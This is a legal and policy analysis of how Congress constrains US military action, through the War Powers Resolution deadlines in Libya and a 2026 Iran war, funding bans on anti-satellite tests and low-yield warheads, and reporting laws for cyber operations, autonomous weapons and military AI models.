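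A group of House members led by Tom Campbell, a California Republican, sued. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the members had no standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The court reasoned that Congress could have passed a law forbidding the operation, cut off its money or impeached the president, and that members who lose a vote cannot ask judges to reverse the result. The three judges disagreed on whether anyone else could sue. Judge Laurence Silberman thought the law's threshold was too imprecise for any court to apply. Judge David Tatel replied that courts had been deciding whether the country was at war since its earliest years.

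President Obama joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya on March 19, 2011, and reported to Congress two days later. The 60 days ran out on May 20 without authorization from Congress, while American aircraft and drones were still striking targets. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer reportedly told Obama that he had to stop or cut back. He sided instead with the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh.

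Koh told the Senate in June that the operation did not amount to hostilities because its mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means used were all limited. NATO had taken command, no American ground troops were fighting and no American had died. The House refused to authorize the campaign by 295 votes to 123, but also refused to cut off most of its funding. The campaign ended in October, about five months past the deadline.

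Koh's position had some precedent, since administrations of both parties had treated brief or low-level fighting as not covered by the law. But it focused on the risk to Americans, while Libyans faced months of bombing. Under this reading, a president who can strike from a safe distance gets more time than one who has to send infantry.

**The boat strikes since 2025.** The second Trump administration took Koh's point about risk much further. On September 2, 2025, American forces killed 11 people when they destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs. Trump reported the strike to Congress on September 4, so the 60-day period ended on November 3. By the end of the year the strikes had killed more than 100 people.

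Shortly before the deadline, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the War Powers Resolution did not apply. He argued that drones launched from ships in international waters were carrying out most of the strikes, and that the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. A month earlier, however, the administration had justified killing suspected smugglers without trial by telling Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Its lawyers were treating the strikes as part of an armed conflict under the law of war but not as hostilities under the War Powers Resolution.

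The legal tests for "armed conflict" and "hostilities" differ, so an operation can in principle meet one and fail the other. But the House committee chose "hostilities" because it was the broader term, so the law's history makes it hard to argue that an armed conflict falls outside the definition. Libya at least had air defenses, while the argument that the boat strikes were not hostilities rested mostly on the enemy's inability to shoot back. Resolutions to stop the strikes failed narrowly in both chambers that fall, and Congress turned to smaller kinds of pressure, such as withholding some of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the strike videos.

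### The war with Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By November, according to Senator Tammy Baldwin, the operation had cost at least $47 billion, and 23 Americans had died in it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The war begins |
| March 2 | Trump reports to Congress |
| April 7 | Ceasefire |
| May 1 | Sixtieth day; Trump writes that hostilities "have terminated" |
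| May 7 | American air strikes on Qeshm port and Bandar Abbas |
| June 3 | House passes a concurrent resolution to end the war |
| June 23 | Senate adopts it, 50–48 |
| June 24 | Senate rejects a joint resolution with the same aim |
| July 7 | American strikes resume; Trump reports them in a letter dated July 10 |
| September 15 | House passes another concurrent resolution, 220–204 |
| September 24 | Senate rejects a similar one, 49–50 |
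| November 19 | Senate rejects the House's September resolution, 48–51 |

Trump's March 2 report used the familiar phrase "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggested that he may have wanted to keep open the argument that the 60-day clock had never started. If so, he gave that up on May 1, when he acknowledged in a letter that hostilities had begun on February 28, the situation that section 4(a)(1) describes.

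On April 30, Hegseth told a congressional hearing that in a ceasefire "the 60-day clock pauses or stops". The next day, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", while warning that the threat from Iran remained significant, according to *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (Jalonick, Groves and Kim, 2026). The Senate had just rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war, and Congress had left town for a week.

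The administration's best argument is that the shooting had mostly stopped. A law meant to get troops out of combat has achieved its purpose if combat ends, and a president has some reason not to ask for a war authorization during peace talks.

Critics replied that American forces were still carrying out acts of war. Just Security pointed to the naval blockade of Iran's ports and to American forces firing on and seizing Iranian vessels. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that there was "no pause button" in the Constitution or the law. The resolution's text supports him, since it provides for extending the 60 days but not for suspending them. The May 7 air strikes the next week supported him too, though Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) quoted an American official as saying that they did not restart the war or break the ceasefire.

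The deadline depends on whether the ceasefire paused the 60-day clock, as Hegseth claimed, or ended the hostilities, as Trump claimed. The ceasefire came 36 days after the March report. If the clock paused on April 7, the July strikes restarted it with 24 days left, and the deadline fell around the end of July. If the hostilities ended in April, the July strikes started a new 60-day clock, and the deadline was September 7. If the clock never stopped, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued in *The War Clock Never Stopped*, the deadline was May 1. All three dates had passed by September 15, when the House voted to end the war, which Congress had still not authorized.

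In his July letter, Trump described the new strikes as "defensive" and "limited". According to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026), he cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and his responsibility to protect Americans and American interests. He gave no end date and said that forces remained ready for further action.

### What the June vote achieved

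On June 23, 2026, the Senate joined the House in voting to end the Iran war, the first time both chambers had used the concurrent resolution clause to order a president out of hostilities. Four Republicans voted with nearly all the Democrats. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the White House said the measure had no legal force because it did not go to the president, that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the hostilities had already ended in April. Trump called it "poorly timed and meaningless".

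The next day the Senate voted down a joint resolution that would have bound Trump if it became law. Two Republicans who had changed sides said they wanted to give the negotiations room. The strikes resumed two weeks later. At least some senators were evidently willing to vote for a symbolic measure but not for one that might take effect.

The June resolution might still bind the president. *Chadha* concerned a power that Congress had delegated to the executive by statute. Defenders of the clause argue that Congress never delegated the power to start a war, so it takes nothing back by passing a resolution against one. On this view, a president who fights without authorization is already acting illegally, and the resolution only confirms it. Most lawyers expect this argument to lose, but no court has ruled on it.

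It is also unclear who could ask a court to rule. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution told Zengerle that the executive would probably ignore the resolution and that "it's not clear who might have standing to sue to enforce it". The earlier cases leave a few possibilities:

- Individual members lost in *Campbell*. In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), a suit by 54 members before the Gulf War, a trial judge said that he could hear such a claim only if a majority of Congress joined it.
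- A whole chamber would have a better claim. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court attached some importance to the fact that the members suing had no authorization from their chambers. To sue over a war, a majority would have to vote for the lawsuit itself.
- A soldier ordered into the fighting has the most direct stake. Nathan Smith, an Army captain who supported the war against the Islamic State but thought it unauthorized, sued President Obama in 2016. A trial judge dismissed the case, and by the time the appeals court ruled, he had left the Army, so that court did not reach the merits.

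Congress held 21 votes on war powers and Iran between February and November, six in the House and 15 in the Senate, according to a New York Times count in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections, partly because of the war. From January they will be able to pass a joint resolution if they stay united and win procedural votes, but overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber.

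Some members of Congress are looking at government funding instead. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) reported that Representatives Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari would oppose any funding package that did not prohibit offensive operations in Iran. Current funding runs out on December 11. As with the NDAA, a president who wants the rest of the package would find such a ban hard to veto.

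### Authorizations that outlive their wars

The 60-day limit does not apply once Congress has authorized a use of force, and the law does not limit how long an authorization lasts. On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized the president to use force against the nations, organizations and people he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had harbored those who did. Representative Barbara Lee cast the only vote against it in either chamber. The operative sentence is about 60 words long and sets no end date or geographic limit.

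The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force clearly covered al-Qaeda and the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The Bush and Obama administrations extended it to "associated forces", meaning groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States, though the phrase does not appear in the text. On that basis, the military struck al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and later al-Shabaab in Somalia, which did not exist as a separate organization in 2001. Presidents have cited the authorization for operations in more than a dozen countries.

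The most strained use of the 2001 authorization was against the Islamic State, which the United States began bombing in August 2014. The group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda had publicly disowned it that February, and the two were fighting each other in Syria. The Obama administration argued that the authorization still covered the group despite the split, because it had fought Americans as part of al-Qaeda and still claimed to be Osama bin Laden's true heir. In February 2015 Obama asked Congress for a new authorization specific to the Islamic State. Congress never voted on it, and the bombing continued under the 2001 authorization.

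Each step followed from the one before, and the enemies were real. Congress also kept funding the operations and in 2011 wrote "associated forces" into a detention law, so members can hardly claim they did not know. Still, no Congress voted on whether to fight al-Shabaab or the Islamic State. Lawmakers had defined the enemy by the September 11 attacks and left the president to decide who was connected with them.

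The authorizations for Iraq also stayed in force long after their original purposes had ended. Congress passed one in 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and another in 2002 against Saddam Hussein's government, which fell the next year. The Trump administration cited the 2002 law in 2020 as legal authority for killing Soleimani, an Iranian, in Baghdad. After several failed attempts, Congress repealed both authorizations in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act left the 2001 authorization in place.

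The war with Iran began ten weeks later. Trump based it on his own constitutional powers, so he did not need the repealed laws. The repeal stops future presidents from using the Iraq laws as a fallback and makes it harder to claim that Congress implicitly approved a war in the region.

### The constitutional dispute

Presidents have objected to the War Powers Resolution since Nixon's veto message. He argued that Congress could not use an ordinary statute to take away powers that presidents had exercised for almost 200 years. He objected in particular that the 60-day limit would end those powers automatically if Congress did nothing, and that an enemy who knew the date could wait for it.

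The objection has some historical support. The framers replaced "make" war with "declare" war in a draft of Congress's powers, partly to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Presidents have since sent forces abroad well over a hundred times without a declaration, and Congress has seldom stopped them. The Office of Legal Counsel has based a test on this practice, under which the president may act alone if an important national interest is at stake and the expected nature, scope and duration of the operation fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense.

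The test works best for short operations, most of which fit within the 60 days the law allows. Lawfare noted that in 2026 the administration justified a far more ambitious campaign with many of the arguments it had made for the single night of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An office that limits the president to operations short of war cannot easily explain how months of bombing and a blockade qualify.

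Executive branch lawyers have accepted the deadline before. In 1980, under President Carter, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress may, as a general matter, limit such uses of force to 60 days. Koh argued that the Libya operation complied with the law and did not challenge its constitutionality. Nixon and several of his successors objected to all or part of the law, but others argued instead about what its words meant, so Trump was wrong to say on May 1 that "every other president considered it totally unconstitutional".

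If an enemy tries to wait out the deadline, Congress can extend the period, and it has usually approved wars when presidents asked. It did so in 1991, 2001 and 2002, by large majorities in the last two cases. The 1991 Senate vote was close, 52 to 47, which suggests that a president with a weak case might well lose. The main disagreement is whether that possibility is a flaw in the law or its purpose. Senator Kevin Cramer, who said he would have voted to authorize the Iran war, doubted the law because "our founders created a really strong executive". Senator Susan Collins, also a Republican, called the deadline a requirement and voted to end the war.

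Under the *Youngstown* test, a president who keeps fighting past the 60th day without Congress's approval acts against its expressed will, so his legal authority should be at its weakest. No court has applied the test to the deadline, because no plaintiff's case has reached the merits.

### Germany's rule of prior approval

In Germany, by contrast, the government needs approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into military operations. The Federal Constitutional Court held in July 1994 that the constitution requires this approval and that a simple majority is ordinarily enough. In 2005 the Bundestag set out the procedure in the Parliamentary Participation Act.

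The German government must submit a request that states the mission, its legal basis, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. Small, low-risk deployments count as approved unless a parliamentary group or at least 5 percent of members asks for a debate within seven days. When there is immediate danger, or when publicity would endanger people the military is rescuing, the government may act first and seek approval as soon as it can. If the Bundestag then refuses, the operation must end. The Bundestag can also withdraw its approval later.

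German governments have argued about definitions too. The law applies when soldiers are involved in armed operations or when such involvement is to be expected. In 2003, during the Iraq war, German crews flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey, and the government treated the flights as routine alliance duty. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, challenged this in the Constitutional Court. The court ruled in 2008 that the government should have asked the Bundestag first, and that judges could fully review whether armed conflict was to be expected. In 2015 it sided with the government over a brief evacuation from Libya in 2011 that had ended before the Bundestag could vote.

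An American opposition party could not have brought the 2003 case, but in Germany a parliamentary group may sue the government on behalf of the Bundestag. A court will then decide what "armed operations" means. No chancellor can call the rule requiring a parliamentary vote unconstitutional, because the Constitutional Court derived it from the constitution. Delay also hurts the German government, which cannot deploy forces without that vote, while a US president whose war is under way benefits each time Congress fails to act.

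The comparison makes the German law look a little better than it is. A chancellor normally leads a majority in the Bundestag, so approval is rarely in doubt, and the Bundestag has never rejected a government's request. The closest vote was in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on sending soldiers to the war in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government and won with two votes to spare. Germany also has no separately elected commander in chief, and it does not fight wars on the American scale. Even so, each request commits the government in writing to a purpose, a number of soldiers and an end date, and the government has to return to the Bundestag if it wants to broaden the purpose, send more soldiers or stay longer.

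## Funding bans on weapons: anti-satellite tests and low-yield warheads

Congress has had more success using funding bans to stop weapons still in development than to stop fighting that has already begun, as some members are trying to do in the Iran war. It refused to pay for an anti-satellite missile in the 1980s and for low-yield nuclear warheads from 1993.

### The anti-satellite missile

The missile, the ASM-135, was small enough for an F-15 fighter to carry. According to The National Interest's *How the U.S. Air Force 'Killed' a Satellite with a Missile*, the pilot had to climb steeply to a spot below the satellite's path and fire within a very short window. The missile then released a spinning cylinder that homed in on the satellite's heat and destroyed the satellite by ramming it.

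Supporters wanted the anti-satellite weapon because the Soviet Union already had one. *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival* (Foelber 1984), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposed a congressional ban on testing and pointed to the Soviet record on space weapons and treaties. Opponents feared an arms race in space. They noted that the Soviets had stopped testing their weapon, and accused President Reagan of not trying hard enough to negotiate a ban.

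Congress at first set conditions on funding for the anti-satellite missile. For fiscal 1984, it withheld money to buy the missile until Reagan sent a report on his policy for anti-satellite arms control, which he did in March 1984. For fiscal 1985, the House voted to stop the tests, but the Senate did not. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the compromise barred tests against an object in space until March 1, 1985, and allowed up to three after that. Reagan also had to certify that he was negotiating in good faith for strict limits on such weapons, which he did on August 20, 1985, according to the Reagan Library (1985).

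On September 13, 1985, Major Doug Pearson fired an anti-satellite missile from his F-15 and destroyed Solwind P78-1, an old research satellite, at an altitude of 345 miles, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. That December, Congress banned any further test "against an object in space" unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out a new one. It renewed the ban for fiscal 1987 and 1988. The Soviet Union carried out no new test, so Reagan never had grounds to lift the ban.

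The ban covered only one kind of test, so the Air Force could still spend money on the missile, build it and even fire it. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* described how the service was already planning more flights, partly to learn whether the heat of flying through the atmosphere would disturb the missile's sensors. Later that year the Air Force flew two more tests, aiming the missile at stars, which give off heat that its sensors could follow.

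Anyone with a good radar could check whether the military was obeying the ban. Destroying the Solwind satellite had scattered hundreds of pieces of debris large enough to track, and the Soviet Union watched American launches closely. Members of Congress could therefore learn that the Air Force had broken the ban without help from an insider.

The Air Force ended the program in 1988. By then its estimated cost had risen from about $500 million to more than $5 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* blames arms control politics, cost overruns and technical glitches. These causes are hard to separate, because it is difficult to finish a missile or defend its budget when testing it against a satellite is prohibited.

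### Low-yield warheads

After the Cold War, weapons scientists at Los Alamos proposed new low-yield nuclear warheads for use against countries such as Iraq. Democratic Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse feared that a president would be more willing to use a smaller warhead. Their amendment to the defense act for fiscal 1994, known as Spratt-Furse, barred the Energy Department from research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new warhead with a yield under five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The amendment had no expiry date. It exempted work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

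Research is much harder to observe than a missile test. A study of a new warhead may involve a few physicists and a computer, so Congress had to rely on the department's budget requests and its lawyers to know whether anyone was doing one. The ban's vague wording also bothered the scientists, who could not easily tell when a general study would become one that "could lead to" a weapon. The George W. Bush administration said that the ban was hindering legitimate research and asked Congress to repeal it.

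The House and Senate debated the request in 2003, and both chambers' defense bills largely followed the administration's recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). AIP also reported that an opponent of repeal said in the Senate debate that no nation had developed lower-yield nuclear weapons since Spratt-Furse took effect. Spratt told the House, in remarks published by GovInfo, that the administration disavowed any intention to build such weapons and had "basically won that argument" over research. Congress repealed the ban that November and replaced it with a narrower rule.

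| Year | What the Energy Department could not do | What would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Research or develop a new warhead under five kilotons | A repeal of the law |
| 2003 | Begin engineering development, or any later phase, of a low-yield weapon | Specific authorization by Congress |
| 2018 | The same | A specific request for funds from the energy secretary |

The 2003 rule was easier to apply because engineering development is a formal stage with its own budget and schedule. Congress also kept control of the research through annual funding. When the Bush administration asked for $9 million to study new warhead concepts in fiscal 2005, Congress provided no money.

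The Trump administration asked for a low-yield warhead in February 2018. In its review of nuclear policy, it argued that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon first, believing that the United States would not answer with a much larger one. The new warhead, the W76-2, would go on the Trident missiles that submarines already carried. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *House Democrats Seek to Kill Small Nuclear Warhead*, engineers modified existing W76 warheads, which have a yield of around 100 kilotons, by reducing the mechanism that boosts the explosion. Outside experts put the new yield at about five kilotons.

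In the defense act that Trump signed in August 2018, Congress authorized the energy secretary to carry out engineering development "and any subsequent phase" of a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles (CustomsMobile reproduces the text with its notes to the U.S. Code). The act also changed the 2003 rule so that the Energy Department only has to request money specifically for any later low-yield weapon. Congress can still refuse the money, but it no longer has to vote separately on whether such a weapon should exist.

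The W76-2 cost little for a nuclear weapon. *Dems' Bill Would Ban Development of Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead* (Leone, 2018) put its fiscal 2019 funding at $65 million and reported on a Democratic bill to ban the warhead. The bill did not pass. Democrats then won the House, and Adam Smith, a co-sponsor of the bill, became chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

In 2019 the House committee voted to keep the low-yield W76-2 warhead off submarines. Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, asked why Congress would "take away options for ourselves when our adversaries have options", as SpaceWar's *US House committee rejects low yield nukes in defense bill* reported. John Garamendi, a Democrat, thought any use of a small nuclear weapon would lead to escalating nuclear strikes. By then the government had paid for the warheads, and an American official told the Free Beacon that all the conversions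 were complete. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban from the final defense act that December, and the Navy sent the first W76-2 to sea on a submarine at about the same time.

Only 16 months had passed since Congress authorized the work. After opponents of the warhead won the House, they had one annual defense bill in which to stop it, and most of the money had been spent by the time negotiators settled the text.

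### Withholding money to get information

Congress can also get information through what staff call a fence, which bars the department from spending some of the funds it has received until it hands over a document or makes a report.

The defense act for fiscal 2026 limited travel spending by Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until he met several conditions. Of the office's travel funds for the year, "not more than 75 percent may be obligated or expended" before then, according to the text quoted in NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*. He had to give the armed services committees the unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats around Latin America. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) adds that the committees also wanted every execute order, the document that directs a military operation to begin. CBS News'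 *House passes NDAA, $900 billion defense policy bill, in 312-112 vote* (2025) also lists overdue reports among the conditions, including one on the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

The committees had a particular reason to ask for raw footage. On September 2, 2025, the military struck a boat, then struck it again, killing two survivors. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the department had left the survivors out of its briefings for months and that senators had learned about them from the press.

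At first the fence on Hegseth's budget seemed to work. On December 16, two days before Trump signed the act, Hegseth said that members of both committees would see the full video of the September 2 strike. The Washington Times (2025) concluded that the fence had "found purchase". But it was one of several pressures on him. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025) noted that both parties were already pressing him to release the video to the public, which he refused to do.

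The committees also received much less than the law required. Hegseth showed them one strike, but the act covered every strike. In an undated statement from his office, *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*, Senator Reed was still asking for video of every strike and for the execute orders, and he noted that existing law required some of this material.

In June 2026 the Senate committee tried again in its defense bill for fiscal 2027, proposing to let Hegseth's office spend no more than 25 percent of its travel money until he handed over the boat videos and several investigations of civilian deaths. One investigation concerns the missile that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war and killed at least 165 people. Stassis (2026) reported in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* that the military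 had by then disclosed 64 boat strikes. The first funding restriction had apparently not produced the videos, since the committee asked for them again and tripled the share of travel money it would withhold. The House committee's bill has no such cut, according to The Washington Times (2026). In November Smith said that the Pentagon was still withholding the report on the school.

A secretary who loses a quarter of his office's travel budget can take fewer trips or let others travel for him. The 1984 fence held back money for a missile that Reagan wanted, and he sent the report on time. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also held back money until the Pentagon produced an overdue independent study of space-based missile defense, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025). That fence may have more force than a travel cut because missile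 defense is one of Trump's priorities.

Fences also face constitutional objections. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) objected to two provisions that restricted funds until his administration reorganized parts of the military or notified Congress of certain changes. He said he would treat them consistently with his exclusive powers as commander in chief. He also claimed the right to withhold information whose release could harm national security, which could cover nearly anything the armed services committees ask for.

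### Why some bans held

The anti-satellite ban had advantages that few other limits on the military share. The government developed and tested the missile itself, so Congress could stop the tests by controlling one agency's budget. Tests were rare, expensive and visible from abroad. Congress put the ban in defense bills, which presidents seldom veto. The ban lapsed each year unless Congress renewed it, so supporters had to win the vote again each time, but members with doubts could vote for it without binding a later Congress.

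Spratt-Furse lasted longer, about ten years, because its opponents needed a new law to get rid of it. But people outside the laboratories could not easily check whether the laboratories were obeying it. The W76-2 was a quick, cheap change to equipment the military already had. Frontier AI models are closer to that case than to the satellite missile, because private companies develop them, the military can put a model to a new use without buying anything, and radar would not detect the change.

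Critics say funding bans are too rigid. Spratt-Furse partly supports this criticism because it restricted studies as well as weapons, and Congress took ten years to correct that. The anti-satellite ban limited American options less. In February 2008 the Navy destroyed a failing spy satellite with a ship-launched missile it had developed for missile defense. The United States had regained the ability to hit a satellite without reviving the old program.

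The other common objection is that a ban binds only the country that passes it. Congress answered this in the 1980s by tying its ban on anti-satellite tests to Soviet behavior. It used a similar clause in a 1992 law on underground nuclear tests. According to the text on Justia, that law forbade American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the prohibition, but the United States chose not to resume testing.

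The Soviet Union did not test an anti-satellite weapon against a satellite while the American ban was in force, but it had stopped testing in 1982, more than three years before the ban began, so the ban may not have been the reason. China destroyed one of its own satellites in January 2007, long after the ban had ended, and Russia has since tested a new anti-satellite missile. The evidence on low-yield warheads is weaker. The 2003 claim that no nation had developed them was hard to verify because governments keep such programs secret, and Russia had inherited a large stock of short-range nuclear weapons, some thought to have low yields.

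Smith, who is expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee again from January, now wants to use a funding ban against a military operation. In Raw Story's *'Ugly fight' looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth's deadly secret war* (2026), he said Democrats could pass a measure denying money "for boat strikes in Latin America" and that they expected to fight Trump's veto.

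## Reporting laws for cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Congress had to withhold travel money to see one boat strike video, but several standing laws already require the Pentagon to report certain operations and weapons. The reports usually go to the defense committees (armed services and appropriations) of both chambers. The oldest law dates from 2013 and the newest from December 2025. These laws come closer than any others to requiring notice of how the military uses AI.

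### Raids and strikes

The main rule on operations is section 130f of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces. The secretary of defense must give the defense committees written notice of any "sensitive military operation" no later than 48 hours after it. Three kinds of operation qualify:

- an operation to kill or capture specific people, whether American forces carry it out or a foreign partner does so in coordination with them
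- an operation in self-defense or in defense of a foreign partner
- an operation to free someone from hostile foreign forces

Congress has widened the rule several times. The 2013 version required notice "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and covered only lethal and capture operations outside the United States and away from major theaters of war. In 2016 Congress set the 48-hour deadline and added self-defense and operations by foreign partners. In 2018 it narrowed the exemption for declared war zones to Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. In 2021 it removed that exemption and added rescues, so the rule now applies in war zones too.

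An air raid on an arms depot still falls outside section 130f unless the military carries it out in self-defense. The department decides how to describe a strike, so it has some control over what it must report. President Trump called the July 2026 strikes on Iran "defensive", which seems to bring them within the rule.

Section 130f doesn't list the facts that a notice must contain. The secretary writes the procedures and must tell the committees 14 days before changing them. A short notice could meet the deadline but omit the most important facts, much as William Casey's single sentence about the Nicaraguan mines did in 1984. For example, section 130f would not have required the department to mention the survivors of the September 2025 boat strike.

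Outsiders can't easily check whether the notices arrive on time, because the committees receive them under procedures meant to protect classified information and the department doesn't have to publish even a yearly count. The best public clue is that Congress amended the law after three years to add a 48-hour limit to the original word "promptly", which suggests that some members thought the notices were coming too slowly.

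### Cyber operations

Section 395, which Congress passed in December 2017, sets the same 48-hour deadline for sensitive cyber operations. Under the U.S. Code, an offensive or defensive operation qualifies if it meets two conditions. Its intended target must be a foreign terrorist organization, or a country, with which American forces are not in hostilities or with which the government has not publicly acknowledged hostilities. The operation must also rate "medium" or "high" for at least one of these risks:

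- collateral effects
- the gain or loss of intelligence
- political retaliation
- detection, when the military wants to stay hidden

The secretary may also treat other operations against such targets as sensitive. The rating for political retaliation comes from an assessment in the operation's own planning document, so the planners help determine whether Congress must be notified of the operation.

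Section 395 gives "hostilities" the same meaning as the War Powers Resolution does, so a president who reads the word narrowly to avoid the 60-day limit on a war also widens the duty to report cyber operations. Once Trump acknowledged the war with Iran, the Pentagon no longer had to send 48-hour notices of cyberattacks on Iran. When he wrote on May 1 that the hostilities had "terminated", he implied that the duty had returned for any later attack that met the risk test.

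Training exercises are exempt if every affected country has agreed to them. Covert action is also exempt, but the president must report it to the intelligence committees. The secretary must also brief the committees every quarter on military activities in cyberspace, including clandestine ones, according to the text on GovInfo. These briefings cover wartime operations too, but can come months after them.

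Ali (2019) argued in the law journal article *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, but the problem probably remains. If a military unit plants hidden access in another country's air defense network and does not use it, the Pentagon can argue that it did not yet intend any cyber effect.

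Under Section 396, the secretary must send the defense committees each quarter the combined results of the military's legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". He must also notify them within 48 hours after the military uses an approved one. The same two exceptions apply as for sensitive cyber operations, but this duty continues during an acknowledged war.

Lawmakers thus receive the results of legal reviews for software that attacks computers. For software that recommends targets to bomb, no equivalent duty exists.

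### Autonomous weapons

The reporting laws on autonomous weapons cover Pentagon policy rather than operations. The department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept the review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons. By that December, according to DefenseScoop (2023), it had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the new process. Congress passed a notice requirement the same month, the first of three in successive defense acts.

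| Defense act | What the secretary must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly, from December 31, 2025 to the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |

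**Changes to the directive.** The department has to brief the committees only when it changes Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, ordered a revision by September 3, but if the department misses that deadline, it does not have to brief Congress until it makes the revision. The text in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) refers only to Directive 3000.09, while the two later laws also cover any successor to it. If the department canceled the directive and issued a new one under a different number, its lawyers could argue that section 251 no longer applied. That reading would be strained, since canceling a directive is a way of modifying it.

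Each yearly report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that officials did not approve. It must be unclassified, but the department can put sensitive details in a classified annex. The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* lets the secretary decide how far back the first report goes.

As Congress prepared to pass this requirement, DefenseScoop (2024) described officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the review and what had happened to them. The first report was due on December 31, 2025. Neither the department nor the committees appears to have publicly confirmed that it arrived, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. In late March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States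 was developing such weapons. The second report is due at the end of this month.

**Waivers.** The notice must explain why the deputy secretary granted the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. If the deputy secretary had waived the review for a new drone on February 28, 2026, when the war with Iran began, he could have waited 30 days, until March 30, to notify the committees. The ceasefire came eight days later.

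*The NDAA*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), notes that the department does not have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and that each yearly report covers only the period since the last one. A waiver could therefore run for years after a single notice. The review proposes requiring an update for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

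The fiscal 2026 act also added legal reviews to the yearly report, so committees should now be able to see whether lawyers examined a weapon, as well as whether senior officials approved it.

### Nuclear decisions

Congress also stated a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the act that created the yearly report. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy mentions weapons systems, checks on messages from those in command, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

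The statement protects human control at the last step, after the president has decided, but leaves more room for AI in earlier steps. Congress described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks, which detect incoming missiles, though it asked for particular care. A model that helped interpret warning data could influence what a president believes in the few minutes available for a decision.

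Section 1638 has no notice requirement and no penalty. A president who wanted to depart from the policy would not have to tell Congress.

### The fiscal 2026 rules on AI models

The defense act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025 contained the first substantial rules for the department's general use of AI models. ETO, the Georgetown University project that runs the AGORA database, counted 37 sections related to AI. Many promote adoption, but four impose safety or security duties relevant to frontier models.

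| Section | Duty | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up a team to design assessments of AI models | June 1, 2026 | Unclear; no duty to publish |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |
| 1535 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 | No public sign of it by June 30 |
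| 1535 | Report to Congress and publish the unclassified part | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1512 | Adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI | June 16, 2026 | Unclear; no duty to publish |
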